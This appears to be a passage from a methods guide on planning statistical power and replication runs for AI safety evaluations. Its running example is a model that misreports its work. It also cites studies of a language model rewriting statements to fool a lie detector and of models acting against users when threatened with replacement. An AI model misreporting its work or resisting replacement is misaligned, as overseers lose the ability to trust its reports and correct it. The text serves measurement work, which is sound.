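More flexible tests can make the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined tests that match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the researcher allows arbitrarily complicated translations between the two. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which makes the test harder to pass but assumes that networks store information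 linearly.

How much this matters depends on the team's goal. If the team only needs to predict what happens when it switches off a certain feature, the measured effect is enough, even if the full mechanism is unknown. If it wants to assure others that it has found everything that makes the model misreport its work, it has to rule out a second path. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who can't do so report all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well, instead of only the one their method returned.

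## Working out how many further runs are needed

A team that only wants to know whether the remark raises the rate of misreporting can plan more exactly than one that wants to explain the mechanism, but it still has to allow for an exaggerated effect, an uncertain baseline and repeated scenarios. In the invented example, allowing for all three raises the number of further runs needed from 510 to about 13,800.

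### Relaxing one assumption at a time

Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of reaching 1.96 sigma. The expected significance then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 sigma.

If the true rate is 4% and the baseline is exactly 2%, 400 runs give 2.49 sigma, so the team needs 400 × (2.80/2.49)², or about 510 fresh runs.

The 4% is probably too high, because the team is following up on it only because it was striking. Suppose the team shrinks the increase by half, to 1 percentage point. The counting formula with s = 4 and b = 8 gives 1.32 sigma for 400 runs, and the requirement rises to about 1,810. (The earlier figure of 2,030 came from halving the significance itself, which is slightly too pessimistic.)

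Next, the team stops assuming the 2% and measures it in a control arm, a batch of equal size without the remark. Both rates now vary by chance, and the number of runs in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 2% and p₁ = 3%, this gives about 3,820 runs per arm.

The team can't write thousands of scenarios, so it runs each one five times. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which raises the number of runs needed to about 6,880 per arm.

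| Assumptions | Runs with the remark | Control runs | Total | Different scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 4%, baseline exactly 2% | 510 | 0 | 510 | 510 |
| Rate of 3% instead | 1,810 | 0 | 1,810 | 1,810 |
| Baseline measured in a control arm | 3,820 | 3,820 | 7,640 | 7,640 |
| Five runs of each scenario | 6,880 | 6,880 | 13,800 | 2,750 |
| Same scenarios in both arms, correlation 0.5 | 5,010 | 5,010 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
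| Same scenarios in both arms, correlation 0.9 | 3,510 | 3,510 | 7,000 | 700 |

The total number of runs needed is 3.6 times as large if the effect is halved, 4.2 times as large if the baseline is measured, and 1.8 times as large if scenarios are repeated. Rerunning only the original 20 scenarios would never be enough, because their effective sample size can't exceed 100.

### Using the same scenarios in both arms

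The last two rows of the table show how many runs the team saves by pairing. The correlation in those rows is between each scenario's misreporting rates in the two arms. The figures come from Miller's formula for paired comparisons.

Pairing also greatly reduces the number of extra runs needed when scenarios are repeated. With a correlation of 0.9, running each scenario once would take about 3,150 scenarios and the same number of runs per arm. Running each one five times would take 11% more runs but less than a quarter of the scenarios. Without pairing, running each scenario five times instead of once would take 80% more runs.

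The two versions of a scenario have to be identical apart from the remark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned comparison in which one arm altered the code repository before giving it to the agent and the other didn't. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because tasks with the same name were no longer the same in both arms.

### Planning by simulation

The formulas assume that the average difference between the arms follows a bell curve, which is doubtful for rare behaviour. If the scenarios' flag rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 2% and a correlation of 0.2, about 93% of control scenarios will have no flags in five runs each. With 700 scenarios, the control arm's 70 or so flags would come from about 48 scenarios.

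The team can avoid the bell curve by simulating the whole experiment:

1. Draw a baseline rate from the plausible range, for example 2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.
2. Draw a rate for each scenario around that baseline.
3. Raise each rate by the assumed effect, perhaps by more in some scenarios than in others.
4. Draw five outcomes for each scenario in each arm, flagged or not flagged.
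5. Apply the planned test and record whether it reaches 1.96 sigma.
6. Repeat all this several thousand times. The share of successes is the power.

In *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens estimates the power of a simple test by simulation, using six lines of code. An estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions, and to within about 0.8 points with 10,000.

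The team should run the simulation for several effect sizes, including zero. With no effect, about 2.5% of the simulated experiments should pass in the expected direction. If many more do, the planned test is faulty, which is much cheaper to learn before paying for the runs. For the unpaired design with 6,880 runs per arm, the formula gives a power of 31% if the true rate is 2.5%, 80% if it is 3%, and over 99% if it is 4%.

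The other inputs need to be varied too. If the correlation within scenarios is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the unpaired design needs about 9,940 runs per arm. If the baseline is 4% and the remark raises it to 5%, the design needs about 12,100, because counts of a more common behaviour vary more by chance. The team can also draw the effect from a distribution, as *Predictive Power Analysis of Multiple Test Procedures Under Arbitrary Dependence* (Karabatsos, 2026) does for many tests at once. The predictive power is then the share of successes.

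### The power analysis of a deception study

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, for example, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and the language model Llama 3.3 could fool an automated lie detector. In each attack, a person or the model had up to ten attempts to rewrite a true statement to look false, or a false one to look true. One of the main hypotheses was that people would be better than the model at making true statements look false.

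The researchers fitted a statistical model to pilot data from 386 attacks, allowing for differences between statements and between topics. They then used it to simulate 1,000 data sets for each possible sample size. Power was the share of data sets with a significant result (p < 0.05) when testing whether the difference between people and the AI model depended on the original statement being true. They ran the simulations once with the pilot's statements and topics, and once with 262 statements and a varying number of topics. Because pilot studies can overestimate effects, they repeated both versions with smaller effects.

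| Assumed effect | Attacks needed with the pilot's statements | Attacks needed with 262 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Full pilot effect | 456 (93% power) | 524 (96%) |
| 75% of it | 608 (at least 80%) | 524 (79%) |
| 50% of it | 1,216 (at least 80%) | 1,310 (87%) |
| 25% of it | Too little power at every size tested | Too little power at every size tested |

They also set the effect to zero and confirmed that about 5% of the simulated data sets gave a false alarm.

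Pfründer and colleagues chose a target of 650 attacks, enough to detect an effect 75% as large as the pilot's but only about half the number needed to detect one 50% as large. They collected 660 but had to exclude 24% rather than the expected 10% or so. That left 501, slightly too few to detect even the 75% effect. They also reported their results at a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of the planned 0.05, which by a rough calculation lowers the power to detect the full pilot effect from about 95% to 85%.

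None of this mattered in the end, because the effect was 13 standard errors from zero. People were much better than the model at making truths look false, and much worse at making lies look true. The pilot had implied an effect only 3 to 4 standard errors from zero, so a pilot can also be far too pessimistic, although the pilot and the main study may have differed in ways that changed the effect. A safety team should run the same kind of repeated simulations with smaller effects, but allow for more exclusions, such as runs that crash or transcripts that the judge can't score.

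### The smallest effect that would change a decision

Lakens and Jarmak both recommend planning for the smallest effect that would matter, which Jarmak defines as the smallest change that would alter the decision. A pilot estimate suggests what a larger study may find, but it can't show what is "worth finding", as *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* puts it. Simulating 75%, 50% and 25% of the pilot effect shows how fragile a plan is, but it doesn't determine which of the three to plan for.

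The safety team might plan to detect the smallest increase that would make it delay a release or add monitoring. If people give the model a million unchecked tasks a day, a 1-point increase means 10,000 more misreported tasks daily, which may well be enough to justify either step. Detecting a smaller increase takes many more runs. The unpaired design needs about 2,050 runs per arm to detect an increase to 4%, 6,880 for 3%, and 24,900 for 2.5%.

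People can reasonably disagree about the smallest effect that matters, and a team with a small budget will be tempted to choose a large one. But others can challenge that choice, whereas the 4% depends on luck in the first batch. A pilot is still useful for estimating the variation between scenarios. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise recommends using pilots to estimate variability but not to supply the effect size.

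Relying on a pilot effect can also leave researchers without a workable plan. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tested whether people cooperate differently when they think a member of their group is an AI. The researchers had committed in advance to basing the sample size on pilot effects, but these were close to zero and implied an unrealistically large sample. They instead chose a sample that could detect a meaningful difference. They later defined a meaningful difference as 5% of the money each player could contribute, and were able to rule out effects of the AI label larger than about 4%. The result would be more convincing if they had set the 5% threshold beforehand.

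If the team cannot agree on a smallest effect, Lakens describes a fallback called safeguard power, which uses the lower end of a 60% confidence interval around the original estimate. In the example, this lowers 2.49 sigma to 1.65 and raises the number of runs in the first row of the table from 510 to about 1,150.

Planning for the smallest effect also makes a negative result useful. If the remark does nothing, the 95% interval from the unpaired design has about an 88% chance of excluding a 1-point increase. The team could then conclude that any effect is probably too small to matter, which it could not say after a failed replication with 400 runs.

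A positive result at 1.96 sigma shows only that the increase is above zero. To show that it exceeds 1 point, the whole confidence interval has to lie above 1 point. If the true increase is 2 points, an 80% chance of showing this requires about 8,190 runs per arm.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

The usual targets of 5% significance and 80% power also imply a judgement about how serious each kind of error is. Lakens traces the 80% to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who considered a false alarm about four times as serious as a missed effect. Cohen hoped that researchers would ignore his convention whenever they had a reason to choose another value, as a safety team testing for a dangerous behaviour does.

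Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, propose choosing the threshold that minimises the average of the two error rates, weighted by their costs if these differ. If only an increase counts and the estimates follow a bell curve, the best threshold is

threshold = d/2 − ln(C × odds)/d

Here *d* is the expected significance at the smallest effect that matters, *C* is the cost of missing a real effect divided by the cost of a false alarm, and the odds are those that the effect is real. With d = 2.80 and even odds:

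| Threshold (sigma) | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real effect | Best if a missed hazard is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 20% | about a fifth as costly as a false alarm |
| 1.40 | 8% | 8% | equally costly |
| 0.58 | 28% | 1% | ten times as costly |

A team that uses 1.96 sigma by habit is acting as if a false alarm were about five times as bad as a missed hazard, which few safety teams would say they believe. The odds that the effect is real matter as much as how bad each error is. If a missed hazard is ten times as bad as a false alarm but the odds of a real effect are only one to ten, the best threshold is again 1.40 sigma.

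Mudge and colleagues recommend treating the two errors as equally serious unless there is a strong reason not to. AI safety often provides such a reason, but a threshold of 0.58 sigma is so low that a small bias in the judge could easily produce a result above it. It would also raise a false alarm in more than a quarter of tests of harmless conditions, and people will stop listening to a team that does that. A low threshold is more reasonable for a cheap, reversible precaution, such as extra monitoring, than for a public claim. If the team can afford it, doubling the runs is better than lowering one error rate by raising the other. With the threshold halfway between zero and the expected significance, both error rates fall from 8% to about 2.4%.

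### What to fix beforehand

These error rates hold only if the team doesn't change the test after seeing the results. Before the first fresh run, it should write down:

- the smallest effect that matters, and what the team will do if it finds one
- the exact model version, the scenarios and the number of runs of each
- the judge, its instructions, and how people will check its flags
- the test, the threshold and any planned early looks
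- the rules for excluding runs, and how many exclusions to expect

A pilot can help with many of these choices, provided its runs stay out of the final analysis. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for comparing how models perform in different languages, uses separate questions for its pilot. The pilot may settle technical details such as time limits, but not the hypotheses, their direction or the reporting thresholds. The plan also reports power simulations under several assumptions about the baseline and the dependence between results, and uses a sample size that gives at least 90% power under the worst of them.

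The way the team writes its scenarios can create an apparent effect before the replication starts. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied what makes models act against their users' wishes. The first versions of their tests typically showed no such behaviour, so they had to adjust the scenarios until some appeared. They warn that if researchers adjust a scenario only in the version that threatens to replace the model, removing the threat will usually reduce the behaviour even if the threat has no influence. This is regression to the mean. The safety team would make the same mistake if it adjusted its scenarios only with the remark in place.

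Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, reduced the problem by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models. They then varied 12 conditions independently across 11 settings and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. A team that suspects several remarks can copy this design so that every run provides evidence about all of them.

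### How to divide the budget

Miller's variance formula implies that, for a fixed number of runs, running each scenario once gives the most precise estimate of an average rate. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) gives a short proof, and *CyclicJudge* (2026) recommends repeats only once there are no new scenarios left to run.

But scenarios also cost money to write and check. Allowing for this, the best number of runs per scenario is

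K = √((ν/σ²) × (cost of a scenario / cost of a run))

Here σ² is the variance between scenarios and ν is the variance between runs of the same scenario. If a scenario costs as much as four runs, the example's correlation of 0.2 gives K = 4 when each arm has its own scenarios. If the arms instead share scenarios and the rates correlate at 0.9, a similar calculation gives about eight runs in each arm.

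*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested such trade-offs on AI agents that search for documents and then answer questions. It compared two search strategies three times, using about 34 million tokens each time.

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

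Adding questions gave the best precision for the same number of tokens. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether it also gave better precision than adding answers per question for the same money, because each new question needs new searches, while repeated answers reuse the same documents. A safety team should therefore compare designs by their full cost, including searches.

Forecasts based on an earlier pilot with 96 questions were within 4% of the measured standard errors. A simpler forecast based only on the number of questions did just as well. The pilot was less reliable for deciding how many searches to run per question. When the number of searches per question rose from two to five on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of the variance due to questions fell from 70% to 32%. Two searches per question are probably too few for planning a budget.

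Adding control runs helps more than adding runs with the remark whenever the baseline is less certain than the rate with the remark. If the team split the 7,640 independent runs from the table into 7,000 with the remark and 640 without, the variance of the difference between the two rates would be 2.7 times as large as with an even split.

Checking the judge comes first if it might make enough mistakes to produce the smallest effect that matters. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed 141 answers from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, more than any other source. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each reduced the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats reduced it by only another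 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Some of this variance would cancel in the team's comparison, because a judge that is always lenient is lenient in both arms. Averaging several judges doesn't help if the remark misleads all of them.

People therefore still need to read transcripts. The paired design with 7,000 runs should produce about 175 flags, which would take one person about 29 hours to read at ten minutes each. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) estimates that a high-quality reference label costs about 16 times as much as a judge's score, so checking every flag would cost about as much as 2,800 more judge scores. That paper recommends spreading a fixed number of labels over a larger sample, which makes sense for measuring average quality, but for a behaviour this rare, the team should read all the flags first and then a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

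Repeats are most useful when the team wants to find dangerous cases rather than measure a rate. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) proposes giving more runs to scenarios that involve payments or irreversible actions, and to those that have already produced failures. The team could use this method to look for the worst misreporting, but it should keep those runs out of the replication, because choosing scenarios for their failures would inflate the rate.
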